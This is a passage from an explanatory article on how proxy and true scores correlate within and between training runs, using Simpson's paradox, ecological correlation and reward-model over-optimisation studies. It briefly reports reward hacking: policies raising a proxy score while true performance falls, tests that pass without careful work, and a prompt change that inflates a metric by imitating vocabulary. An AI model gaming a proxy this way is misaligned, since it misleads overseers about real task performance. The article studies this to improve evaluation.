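# Within-run and between-run correlation of proxy and true scores

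## Proxy scores, true scores and the two ways they can be correlated

An optimisation run improves something step by step to raise a score. Training a machine-learning model is one example, and an automated search through candidate programs is another. Someone who wants a robot that opens the right drawer, or a drug that prolongs life, can rarely measure that outcome at every step, so they optimise something easier to measure, called the *proxy score*. The *true score* is the outcome they want, or the best independent measure of it that they have.

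People usually justify a proxy by citing its correlation with the true score. But with several runs, you can compute more than one correlation, and these can differ in size and even in sign.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In reinforcement learning, the robot's control program (its policy) attempts the task, receives a reward for each attempt and shifts towards whatever earned more. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses camera frames and the written instruction to estimate the probability that the attempt succeeded. That estimate is the proxy score. The true score is the share of attempts in which the simulator records the middle drawer open by at least 54 mm. Robometer never receives this record.

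The team started five runs from the same initial policy. Each run had its own random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training, and went through 40 rounds of 126 attempts. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved at any point in training. The team scored the policies on the same 512 test situations before and after training. The proxy score, from Robometer, rose by .137 on average, and the true score, the success rate, rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer and failed the task also rose, by 10.9 percentage points, which neither score would reveal.

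### Three correlations on one scatter plot

Two measurements per run give only a start and an end. With more checkpoints, and with runs that differ more from one another, there is enough to draw. Suppose a team trains three policies by three different recipes (a recipe being the choice of data, reward and settings), saves each of them three times, and scores every checkpoint on both measures. These are made-up figures, with the proxy score first and the success rate second:

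| Run | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .30, 24% | .35, 22% | .40, 20% |
| B | .40, 34% | .45, 32% | .50, 30% |
| C | .50, 44% | .55, 42% | .60, 40% |

Each checkpoint is a dot on a scatter plot, with the proxy score on the horizontal axis and the true score on the vertical axis. Each run has its own colour, and a line joins its checkpoints in the order the team saved them. The three short lines all slope down to the right, and each successive line sits higher and further to the right than the one before it.

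The *within-run correlation* is the correlation among the dots of one colour. Here it is −1 in every run, because each gain in the proxy came with a loss of success. Real runs give less tidy values that differ from run to run, so an analyst reports some average of them. For the *between-run correlation*, the analyst replaces each run with one dot and correlates the three dots. Here it is +1, because the recipes with higher proxy scores have higher success rates. The *pooled correlation* is the correlation among all nine dots, regardless of colour. Here it is about .79, which many teams would take as a good reason to trust the proxy, although further training on it made the policy worse in all three runs. The weight of each of the other two correlations in the pooled correlation depends on how far apart the runs are, compared with how much the scores change within each run.

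The single dot for a run can show the average of its checkpoints, its last checkpoint, or the checkpoint with the best proxy score. In the made-up table, all three choices give a correlation of +1. In real data they can give different correlations, if only because a run's best proxy score is partly luck. It helps to fix the choice in advance, as *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) does for three training methods with three seeds each. It uses the final checkpoint of every run, at 2,628 steps for one method and 21,140 for the other two, and doesn't select checkpoints by validation score.

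In this design, the meaning of "between runs" also depends on which runs are compared. The three runs of each method differ only in their training seed, and two of the methods share one starting model across all their runs. A between-run correlation over the three seeds of one method would therefore describe only variation due to the seed. A correlation over all nine runs would mix that variation with the differences between methods, repeating the problem of the pooled cloud at the level of whole runs. Anyone who reports a between-run correlation needs to say what the runs had in common and what varied.

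### Which decision needs which correlation

The within-run correlation is the one that matters when deciding when to stop a run or which of its checkpoints to keep, because the choice is among checkpoints of the same run. Anything that raises or lowers the whole run's scores together doesn't affect that choice. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats a completed run as a sequence of checkpoints, from which a rule keeps the one with the best value of some signal, such as accuracy on a limited number of validation examples. The experiments hold the run, the candidate checkpoints and the test items fixed, and vary only the amount of validation data used to choose.

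Deciding when to stop a run is harder than picking a checkpoint from a finished one. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compares picking a checkpoint after a run has gone its full planned length with early stopping, which ends training once the validation criterion has failed to improve for a while. Under early stopping, the criterion also determines which checkpoints exist, so a temporary dip in the proxy can end a run before its best point. The paper measures each choice by the gap between the chosen checkpoint's test performance and the best test performance anywhere in the full run. How well a criterion did depended on its relation to the target measure and on whether it was used to stop training or only to pick a checkpoint afterward.

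When the proxy and true scores are negatively correlated within a run, choosing a checkpoint by its proxy score can mean choosing a worse one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models that learn from a "rewarder", a second model that rates their answers, while a separate "Gold" judge supplies the reference rating. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the rating from the model's own rewarder rose from 1808.3 to 1971.5 while the Gold rating fell from 802.8 to 501.5. This is over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true score falls. A team choosing between those two checkpoints by the proxy score would have kept the later one and lost about 300 Gold points. The paper calls this a divergence between two measures and does not claim that human readers would have found the later answers worse.

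Nothing in that run helps us choose between runs. The paper fits each rewarder's ratings separately, so a rating of 1900 from one rewarder and 1800 from another are not on the same scale. This doesn't affect a within-run correlation, which depends only on whether the proxy rose or fell along one run, but a between-run correlation needs one proxy on one scale for all the runs.

Choosing among finished runs, seeds or recipes is the between-run decision, and the robot experiments show that single runs can be a poor guide to it. Luo and colleagues also trained five runs from the same initial policy directly on the simulator's record of task completion. Those runs gained less on Robometer's scale (.062 against .137) but more in success (13.9 points against 10.2). Both kinds of training raised both scores, yet choosing between them by Robometer score would have meant taking the one with less success.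 The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the 95% interval for the difference in success just reaches zero. It also comes from only one pair. Across all five rewards the team tried from this starting policy, the average gains in the two scores correlate at about .41, which is indistinguishable from zero with only five points. A second starting policy gives firmer evidence, though of a missed difference rather than a reversal. Both kinds of training again raised both scores, but they differed by 4.9 points in success, with a margin of error of 3.0, and by only .006 on Robometer's scale, well within the margin of error. The Robometer score therefore gave no basis for choosing between them.

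Changing only the random seed can cause the same problem. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning at different stages of a language model's pretraining, compares a lucky and an unlucky seed from a model that had seen only 4 billion tokens of text. Their training-reward curves are nearly identical, but their validation rewards diverge midway through, and the unlucky run ends at only 10%, all of it credit for the format of the answers. Two runs are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that a proxy that hardly varies between runs cannot rank them, even if it closely tracks progress within each run.

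Sometimes a team pools the checkpoints from all its runs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The pooled correlation is relevant to this choice because the team is selecting a run and a checkpoint at the same time. However, it describes only that set of checkpoints. It changes if the team adds another run or saves checkpoints twice as often near the end of every run, even though the proxy is the same.

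### Where the problem was first seen

Pooling groups can create a correlation that exists in none of them. The British statistician G. Udny Yule described this problem in 1903 in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*. He imagined a trait that half of all fathers and sons have, and a tenth of all mothers and daughters, with no inheritance in either line. If the two records are mixed in equal parts, 30% of all offspring have the trait, but 43% of the offspring of parents with the trait have it, so the trait appears to be inherited. Yule showed that this happens only when the grouping is associated with both attributes. For measured quantities, he noted that pooling two records with zero correlation produces a spurious correlation if the mean of each variable differs between the records. Two training runs meet that condition when they differ in both average proxy score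 and average true score.

Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, constructed a stranger case, in which an association is present in both groups and disappears in the total. In his medical version, 8 of 13 treated men survive against 4 of 7 untreated, and 12 of 27 treated women against 2 of 5 untreated, so the treated survive at a higher rate in both sexes. When the sexes are combined, 20 of 40 treated patients survive against 6 of 12 untreated, which is half in each case. Simpson applied the same numbers to a pack of playing cards, some of which a baby had dirtied. Colour replaces survival, plain or court card replaces treatment, and dirty or clean replaces sex. For the cards, the combined table gives the sensible answer, since dirt has nothing to do with how many red cards in a pack are court cards. For the patients, he thought it absurd to dismiss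 a treatment that helps both men and women. The arithmetic is identical in both examples, so which table to read depends on the question being asked. For optimisation runs, that question is the decision someone has to make.

The name "Simpson's paradox" dates from 1972. It now covers full reversals as well as the vanishing association that Simpson described.

A year before Simpson, the sociologist W. S. Robinson had come at the matter from the side of group averages. Many studies of his day correlated the percentages of districts or states and drew conclusions about the people living there. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, tested that habit on the 1930 US census, for the population aged ten and over. About 9.9% of foreign-born residents were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, so among persons the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy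 was positive, if small. Among states it was clearly negative. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. He made the same comparison for race, between Black and white residents:

| Correlation with illiteracy | Among persons | Among states | Among nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign birth | .118 | −.526 | −.619 |
| Being Black | .203 | .773 | .946 |

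Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data for foreign birth. They corrected the state correlation to −.46, which is still negative, so the argument holds.

Robinson also explained why the correlation among states can differ from the correlation among persons. A state's percentages depend only on how many residents are foreign-born and how many are illiterate. The correlation among persons also depends on how many residents are both, which those totals don't determine. Similarly, the average scores of twenty runs don't determine how the scores changed from checkpoint to checkpoint within any run. Robinson distinguished three correlations, which match the three on the scatter plot. His "total individual correlation" is the pooled one, his "ecological correlation" is the between-run one (with each area weighted by its population), and his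 "within-areas" correlation is the within-run one.

He was not the first to make this point. The blog post *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) quotes a passage in which Hubert and Wainer point to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike with the same message, and credit Selvin with the label "ecological fallacy" in 1958.

Writers often treat the ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox as the same thing. Simpson's paradox is a feature of a data set in which a trend holds inside every group but vanishes or reverses in the combined data. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of taking a relation among group averages for a relation among the members of the groups. This mistake doesn't require a reversal. Robinson's correlations for race have the same sign at every level, but a reader who took .946 as the correlation among persons would still overstate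 it almost fivefold. Robinson's reversal for foreign birth is not, as reported, an example of Simpson's paradox, because he compared the correlation among states with the correlation in the whole population and did not report the correlations inside each state.

In optimisation, a team commits the ecological fallacy when it finds that, across many finished models, those with higher proxy scores are better, and concludes that raising one model's proxy score further will make that model better too. In the made-up table above, a team acting on that conclusion would lose two points of success with every checkpoint. It is no safer to see the proxy rise with the true score inside one run and conclude that proxy scores will rank different runs correctly. Epidemiologists know a version of this second error. According to *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*,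 decades of warnings after Robinson left many of them believing that associations among individuals are intrinsically more truthful than associations among groups. That belief doesn't help a team choosing which of five finished runs to release, because each run is a group.

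## How the two correlations can have opposite signs

The pooled correlation is a weighted sum of the between-run and within-run correlations, and either can outweigh the other.

### Splitting the covariance

We write x for the proxy score and y for the true score. For each checkpoint, we subtract the overall average of x from x, do the same for y, and multiply the two differences. The *covariance* of x and y is the average of these products over all checkpoints. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations.

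A checkpoint's distance from the overall average has two parts:

x − overall average = (run average − overall average) + (x − run average)

The same holds for y. Multiplying the two sums gives four products, and two of these combine a run part of one score with a checkpoint part of the other. Those two cancel, because the run part is the same number for every checkpoint of a run, while the checkpoint parts of that run add up to zero. The remaining products give

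total covariance = between-run covariance + within-run covariance

The between-run term uses only the run averages. The within-run term uses each score minus its run's average, a subtraction called *run-mean centring*.

The variance of each score splits in the same way. Let ηx² (eta squared) be the share of the proxy's variance that lies between runs, and ηy² the same share for the true score. The run averages of x then have a standard deviation of ηx times the overall one, and the centred scores have √(1−ηx²) times the overall one. Since a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, dividing the whole equation by the overall standard deviations gives

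r_pooled = ηx·ηy·r_between + √(1−ηx²)·√(1−ηy²)·r_within

Robinson published this identity in 1950, rearranged to give the correlation among areas, but omitted the derivation for lack of space. Bliese's *Covariance Theoreom Decomposition of Bivariate Two-Level Correlation* describes an R function that returns all six quantities on the right-hand side.

The identity is exact only if r_between weights each run by its number of checkpoints and r_within is a single correlation computed from the centred scores of all runs. Runs whose scores vary more therefore count for more in r_within. Suppose the proxy and true scores in one run are both −3, 0 and +3 relative to the run's averages, with a correlation of −1, and those in another are −1, 0 and +1, with a correlation of +1. The plain average of the two correlations is 0, but r_within is −.80.

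*Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (Tu, Li and Shepherd, 2024) derives the same formula for the population from which the groups come. This version assumes that a group's level is independent of the deviations inside it and that the deviations have the same variances and covariance in every group. The identity holds for recorded scores without either assumption. The distinction matters when a run has few checkpoints, because its average then still contains some of the checkpoint-to-checkpoint variation. The paper also shows that the formula holds approximately for Spearman's correlation, which uses the order of the scores instead of their values.

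When half of each score's variance lies between runs, the pooled correlation is the average of the within-run and between-run correlations. A larger between-run share gives the between-run correlation more weight and the within-run correlation less. The two weights add up to 1 only if the share is the same for both scores. If 10% of the proxy's variance and 90% of the true score's variance lie between runs, each weight is .30, so the pooled correlation cannot exceed .60, even if the other two are both +1. A proxy that tracks progress well within runs and ranks runs well can therefore have a mediocre pooled correlation.

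Slopes are simpler than correlations. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) shows that the slope of the line fitted to all the points always lies between the within-group slope and the between-group slope. The weight on the between-group slope is ηx², which doesn't depend on the spread of the true score.

Robinson reported a correlation of .118 between foreign birth and illiteracy among all persons and a negative one among states, but no figure for persons within the same state. The identity implies that the average within-state correlation was positive and larger than .118, because the states contribute a negative amount to the total, so the within-state part must contribute more than .118, and its weight cannot exceed 1. The sign therefore fully reverses between the two levels. *Elliptical Insights* understates the size of the within-state correlation by using .118 for it, with the sign reversed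 because the paper counts literacy rather than illiteracy.

### Two examples with nine checkpoints

Three runs have three checkpoints each, with the proxy score first and the true score second:

| Run | Early | Middle | Late | Run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| B | (4, 6) | (5, 5) | (6, 4) | (5, 5) |
| C | (7, 9) | (8, 8) | (9, 7) | (8, 8) |

Inside every run the true score falls by one point for each point the proxy gains, so r_within is −1. The run averages lie on a rising line, so r_between is +1. For each score, the squared distances from the overall average of 5 add up to 60, of which 54 come from the run averages and 6 from movement inside the runs. The share between runs is therefore .90 for both scores, and the identity gives

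r_pooled = .90 × (+1) + .10 × (−1) = .80

A team that keeps the checkpoint with the highest proxy score takes (9, 7), the worst checkpoint in the best run, C. That checkpoint still has a higher true score than every checkpoint in A and B, so the team may never notice that C's early checkpoint scored two points higher.

Now stretch each run, leaving its average where it was, so that the outer checkpoints lie 3 points from the average instead of 1. Run C becomes (5, 11), (8, 8), (11, 5), and the other two change in the same way. (The scale is arbitrary, so it doesn't matter that A now has scores below zero.) The within-run correlation is still −1 and the between-run correlation is still +1, but the pooled correlation is now 0. Stretching further makes it negative:

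| Distance of outer checkpoints from run average | Share of variance between runs | r_between | r_within | r_pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .90 | +1 | −1 | .80 |
| 3 | .50 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | .20 | +1 | −1 | −.60 |

With a distance of 3, the checkpoint with the highest proxy score is (11, 5). Its true score of 5 equals the average true score of all nine checkpoints, so the team would have done as well on average by picking one at random. The best checkpoint, with a true score of 11, is in the same run.

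Training longer or saving the first checkpoint earlier can widen the range of scores within a run in this way. Adding a run from a much stronger starting model has the opposite effect on the pooled correlation, because it moves the run averages apart. Two teams can therefore correctly report pooled correlations of .80 and 0 for the same proxy.

The between-run correlation also depends on how runs are grouped. Robinson's correlations were further from zero for nine regions than for 48 states, and he used the identity to explain why. Merging areas puts more of the variation inside them, which lowers both η values and pushes the between-area correlation away from zero. The within-area correlation also tends to rise, which has the opposite effect, but he found that the change in the η values usually matters more. A laboratory that averages its three seeds for each recipe into a single dot is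 doing the same kind of merging. The correlation among its recipes will probably be further from zero than the one among individual runs, though the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

The signs can also be the other way round:

| Run | Early | Middle | Late | Run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 7) | (2, 8) | (3, 9) | (2, 8) |
| B | (4, 4) | (5, 5) | (6, 6) | (5, 5) |
| C | (7, 1) | (8, 2) | (9, 3) | (8, 2) |

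Here every run improves on both scores during training, but the runs with higher proxy scores have lower true scores. The within-run correlation is +1, so someone who watched only run C would have seen the proxy track the true score perfectly. The between-run correlation is −1 and the pooled correlation is −.80. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy score now gives (9, 3), the best checkpoint of the worst run, while even the least trained checkpoint of run A has a true score of 7.

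*Elliptical Insights* plots a well-known data set on iris flowers in which the two correlations have opposite signs. Within each of three species, longer sepals tend to be wider, but the correlation over all the flowers is slightly negative because species with longer sepals on average tend to have narrower ones.

### Four causes of a reversal

The identity doesn't explain why the two correlations should differ in sign in the first place. It helps to write the proxy score as the true score plus an error, with both on the same scale. Then

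covariance of proxy and true score = variance of true score + covariance of error and true score

The left side is negative only if the error increases as the true score falls, strongly enough that their covariance outweighs the variance of the true score. This condition applies separately to the checkpoints within a run and to the run averages.

A large error in the proxy can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. This proxy ranks outputs in the same order as the true score, so picking the best-scoring of many outputs cannot make the result systematically worse. Whether an error does harm depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. If the proxy is too high by a constant amount within each run, and that amount differs between runs, choosing among one run's checkpoints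 is still safe, but choosing among runs may not be.

**Over-optimisation** can make the within-run correlation negative. In the best-known measured curves, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises, the true reward rises and then declines as training moves the model away from its starting point. A single within-run correlation can hide this pattern. For example, suppose five checkpoints have (proxy, true) scores of (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 1). The first three have a correlation of +1, so a team that saved only those would report a perfect proxy. The last three have a correlation of −1, and all five together have a correlation of 0.

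The decline can come early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run for a legal reasoning model in which the proxy reward rose from −.350 to −.088 in the first 45 of 476 steps while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other paths the true score can take in theory under stated conditions, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. An imperfect proxy alone doesn't determine which path a run will follow.

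**A shared time trend** makes the within-run correlation positive without either score affecting the other. If a model becomes more fluent and makes fewer mistakes as training proceeds, a proxy that measures only fluency will rise with accuracy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes the resulting failure with software tests. Careful development produces both good code and unit tests, so code with tests tends to be better. But a language model told to add tests can write ones that pass without doing the careful work, and this doesn't improve the code.

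*Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) works through three correlations that fit this case. Suppose the proxy and true scores correlate at .5, and the number of training steps correlates at .8 with the proxy score and .7 with the true score. The trend alone would produce a correlation of .8 × .7 = .56 between the scores, which is more than the .5 observed. The relation is therefore negative when the number of steps is held fixed, and a proxy score one standard deviation higher goes with a true score .167 standard deviations lower. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes the general pattern as two pathways between a pair of variables, one through a third variable and one independent of it. Simpson's paradox occurs when the total correlation and the part independent of the third variable have opposite signs.

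Correlations between quantities that change over time are also unreliable when computed over a short stretch. Yule (1926), in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, studied two waves of the same period, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle their correlation is zero. Over a short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to +1 or −1, depending on the stretch. A training run is a short stretch of this kind. Two hundred checkpoints along two smooth rising curves will give a correlation near +1, but they carry little more information than a handful would. Sprenger and Weinberger (2026), in *Notes to Simpson’s Paradox*, point out that establishing an association between quantities that change systematically with time requires separate methods.

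The trend can also affect the between-run correlation. If some runs are longer than others and the analyst represents each run by its last checkpoint, the longer runs will tend to have higher proxy and true scores.

**Differences in starting model or data** make the between-run correlation positive. A run that starts from a more capable model, or trains on cleaner data, is likely to end higher on both the proxy and the true score, whatever the optimisation does. In the first nine-checkpoint table, each run loses true score as it goes on, but C started so far ahead that it remains the best. Robinson's immigrants are the closest documented parallel, since they tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. *Elliptical Insights* gives a hypothetical one, in which people with higher incomes die less often from heart disease within each country, but richer countries have more of it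 because their diets are worse. In that example, as in the runs, a factor that varies only between groups produces a correlation that is absent or reversed within them.

This explanation is plausible for optimisation runs, but the evidence for it is indirect. A direct test would be to apply one training recipe to several starting models and check whether r_between shrinks when the comparison includes only runs from the same starting model.

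**Differences in how far runs exploit the proxy's errors** weaken the between-run correlation and can make it negative. Runs may differ in which of the proxy's flaws they find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case from a search over prompts, in which one change raised a measure called rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected vocabulary, without making the prompt more precise at identifying defects. A run that finds such a change will get a higher proxy score than one that doesn't, but the change won't raise its true score. This case concerns one change to a prompt, so it doesn't show how often such changes alter the ranking of whole runs.

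Exploitation that doesn't lower the true score can't by itself make r_between negative. If the errors vary as much between runs as the true scores do, but are unrelated to them, r_between falls from 1 to about .71. It can be negative only if the runs that exploit more have lower true scores, for instance because effort that goes into pleasing the rater no longer goes into the task. In the second nine-checkpoint table, the average error is −6 in run A, 0 in B and +6 in C, while the true score falls from 8 to 5 to 2.

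Several of these causes can act on the same set of runs, so the sign of a correlation doesn't identify its cause. A starting model that raises both scores can hide differences in exploitation, and a shared trend can hide the start of over-optimisation.

### Whether Pearl's causal argument settles which correlation to use

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that data alone can never tell an analyst whether to read the grouped or the combined figures. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, uses 80 patients, half of whom took a drug:

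| | Recovered with drug | Recovered without drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug looks helpful overall because men recover more often with or without it, and most of those who took it were men. The separate rows for men and women correctly show that the drug does harm. If the two groups were instead two levels of blood pressure measured after the treatment, with every number unchanged, the combined row would give the right answer. The drug can change blood pressure, so comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would remove any effect the drug has through that change. The right decision therefore depends on what caused what, even though the data on the 80 patients are the same in both cases.

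Pearl's rule for telling the cases apart is the *back-door criterion*. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Conditioning on a variable (comparing only observations that share its value) is right if the treatment doesn't affect the variable and the variable blocks every path that enters the treatment through an arrow. Such paths carry associations that the treatment didn't produce.

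Conditioning on a variable can create an association even when the variable comes before the treatment. Two coin tosses are independent, but if you know that at least one came up tails, a head on the first means the second was tails. Similarly, a collection that includes only models with a high proxy score or a high true score can show a negative between-run correlation even when the two scores are unrelated.

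In applying the rule here, the proxy score is the treatment, the true score is the outcome and the run is the group. The starting model, the data and the random seed precede both scores and influence them. The run therefore has the same role as the patient's sex, and the analyst should condition on it. This is a good reason to prefer the within-run correlation to the pooled one when asking what happens as a run's proxy score rises. By the same rule, the analyst should avoid grouping checkpoints by something that the proxy score determines, such as whether early stopping ended the run.

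The within-run correlation still doesn't measure cause and effect, because training time affects both scores. Pearl notes that a relation can reverse again with each variable the analyst adjusts for. In his example, students who smoke get higher grades, but lower grades once the analyst adjusts for age, and higher grades again once the analyst also adjusts for parents' income.

A team can't usefully set a proxy score directly, the way a doctor can give or withhold a drug. The proxy and true scores are both measurements of the same model, and overwriting one of them in the log would leave the model unchanged. The team can train the model further to raise the proxy, but the effect on the true score depends on how the training raises the proxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation in some reference set of outcomes doesn't imply that the policy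 with the highest expected proxy score also has the highest expected true score. A proxy therefore needs to be validated under the selection and the interventions that it will guide.

Choosing among finished models doesn't change any of them, so it requires only a good prediction. This follows Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. When a patient's sex is unknown, recovery is more likely for a treated patient than for an untreated one (50% against 40%) because the treated patient is more likely to be a man. That prediction is right even though the drug is harmful. Similarly, a team choosing which of several finished runs to release can rely on the between-run correlation even if it comes entirely from the starting models. A team choosing among the saved checkpoints of one run can rely on a within-run correlation even if it comes entirely from a time trend.

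Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem clarifies the difference between the two kinds of decision. An action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup must also make it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The same reasoning applies to average scores. In the first nine-checkpoint table, training every run from its early to its late checkpoint raises the average proxy score from 4 to 6 and lowers the average true score from 6 to 4. Training doesn't move checkpoints between runs, so when it lowers the true score in every run, it must also lower the overall average, however high the pooled correlation is. Discarding every checkpoint with a proxy score below 7 raises both averages from 5 to 8, because only run C is left. The theorem doesn't apply here, because discarding checkpoints raises the average true score by changing the mix of runs.

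*Comment*, a contribution to the debate over Simpson's paradox, argues that it is more productive to ask which conditioning would answer the question exactly if all the data were available than to ask whether to condition. A team choosing among finished runs would compare them as they stand, including any advantages they started with. A team deciding whether to continue run C would want to know its true score after further training on the proxy. The team can't know that before deciding, but it can continue a few similar runs and measure their true scores during training.

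## Reinforcement learning experiments in which the true score is known

Computing either correlation requires a true score for every checkpoint. For a language model, the true score is usually people's opinion of its answers, and asking people to rate thousands of answers at every checkpoint would cost too much. Researchers who study over-optimisation therefore use a second model in place of human raters.

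### How a gold reward model supplies the true score

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to write answers that score highly. The reward model's score is the proxy, and people's opinion is the true score.

These experiments use a "gold" reward model, usually larger than the proxy, and treat its scores as the true scores. Usually, the gold model labels pairs of answers, a weaker proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains only on the proxy's scores. Both reward models then score the same answers at every checkpoint. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made this design well known.

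Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, followed the same steps. They trained a proxy on 20,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. The two models ranked the answers the same way in 85.7% of 5,000 other pairs. They then trained a small language model on the proxy for 300 updates. The proxy and gold models scored its answers to 512 held-out prompts before training and after every fifth update, which gave 61 pairs of scores per run. They ran each training method with five random seeds.

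The gold score is only a substitute for readers' opinions. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the gold judge agreed with the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. Nobody checked how well it agrees with readers on stories from a heavily trained policy, which can look quite different. At the gold peak of one run, for example, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. Another language model also compared 80 pairs of stories from two kinds of training, and it chose the story from the training with higher gold ratings in only 42 pairs.

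The proxies in that study were trained on the gold judge's labels and belong to the same model family, so they probably share some of its errors. Shared errors make the proxy scores agree more closely with the gold scores than they would with readers' scores.

### The rise and fall of the gold score along a run

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from its starting point. They based this distance on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each answer that the current policy writes, you divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero at the start and grows as the policy writes more of the answers that it used to write rarely. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in their reinforcement learning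 runs roughly followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R(d) is the gain in gold score since the start, and α and β are positive numbers that the team fitted for each proxy. The slope of this curve is α − β − β ln d. It reaches zero where ln d = α/β − 1, so the gold score peaks at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at the peak is β·d*. It falls to zero where ln d = α/β, which is at d = e·d*, about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

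With α = 1 and β = .3, for example, the gold score has gained about 2.6 at d = 5 and 3.1 at its peak near d = 10.3. The gain falls to 2.0 at d = 20 and to zero at d = 28. If the proxy score rises in proportion to d and a team saves ten checkpoints at d = 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, the within-run correlation is .94 over the first five checkpoints, −.99 over the last five and .13 over all ten. All three correlations come from the same run and the same proxy, so a within-run correlation means little unless the team also reports which part of the run it covers.

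The peak's position is also very sensitive to the fitted numbers. Lowering β from .3 to .25 moves the peak from 10.3 to 20.1. A team therefore can't expect to predict the peak of its next run from the curve of an earlier one unless the two runs are very similar.

The 2022 formula was fitted to one set of models, but runs from 2026 have the same general shape. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* has each judge compare pairs of stories and converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, so a difference in rating corresponds to a probability of winning. In the run described earlier, the proxy rating rose and the gold rating fell between steps 320 and 460. The fitted ratings imply that the proxy judge would pick a story from step 460 over one from step 320 about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would pick the step-320 story about 85% of the time.

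The turning point depended on the size of the policy. With one kind of judge, the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, reached its peak gold rating around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the record at step 460. So around step 200, further training on the same judge was still raising the gold rating of some policies, while the largest was past its peak.

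A late turn can also change which of two runs looks better. The study compares two policies of the same size, one with a judge that the team had trained for the task and one with an off-the-shelf judge:

| Gold rating | Trained judge | Off-the-shelf judge |
|---|---|---|
| At each run's peak | 803 | 542 |
| At step 450 | 577 | 414 |
| At step 460 | 502 | 542 |

Comparing the runs by their last checkpoints gives opposite rankings depending on whether training stops at step 450 or step 460. Each judge has only one run, and the paper doesn't claim that the late lead is statistically significant. The peaks clearly favour the trained judge, but finding them requires the gold ratings.

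Wang and colleagues compared nine training methods, averaging each over five seeds. The average gold scores peaked at KL divergences between 27 and 45 (d between 5.2 and 6.7). The proxy score kept rising while several of the gold curves flattened or fell. Their own method adds a bonus to the proxy score to limit the policy's worst-case regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best possible policy if the true reward differs somewhat from the proxy. This method reached the highest gold peak, a gain of 1.43 against 1.27 for GRPO, the standard algorithm it builds on. It peaked closer to the starting policy than GRPO did (a KL divergence of 32 against 39), so a later peak doesn't explain its lead. The team used gold scores to tune this method, which may account for part of the lead.

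Averaging over seeds also hides when the true score starts to fall in each run. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small language model to write short stories. A much stronger model stood in for the human expert and supplied the true score. When the small model trained on a weak proxy, the true score rose at first and began to fall within a few hundred steps, but the exact step could vary greatly between runs. If some runs are still improving while others are getting worse, the average curve can be flat at that step even though no individual run is.

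For one family of proxies, Ye and Benton measured the true score during the run to detect when it began to fall. They paused every 50 steps and collected 100 expert ratings. If the expert's score had dropped by at least one standard deviation since the last check, they stopped and updated the proxy. This procedure doesn't require the within-run correlation to stay positive, but the expert spends much of their time on these checks and on choosing between proxies.

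### Correlations among the answers of one checkpoint

A policy can write many different answers to the same prompt, so the proxy and true scores can be correlated across the answers of a single checkpoint as well as across the checkpoints of a run. In an idealised kind of training, the correlation across answers determines what happens next in the run.

Let x be the proxy score of an answer, y its true score and p its probability under the current policy. Suppose a training step multiplies each p by exp(ηx), for a small η, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Answers with high proxy scores become more likely. Differentiating the new averages with respect to η gives

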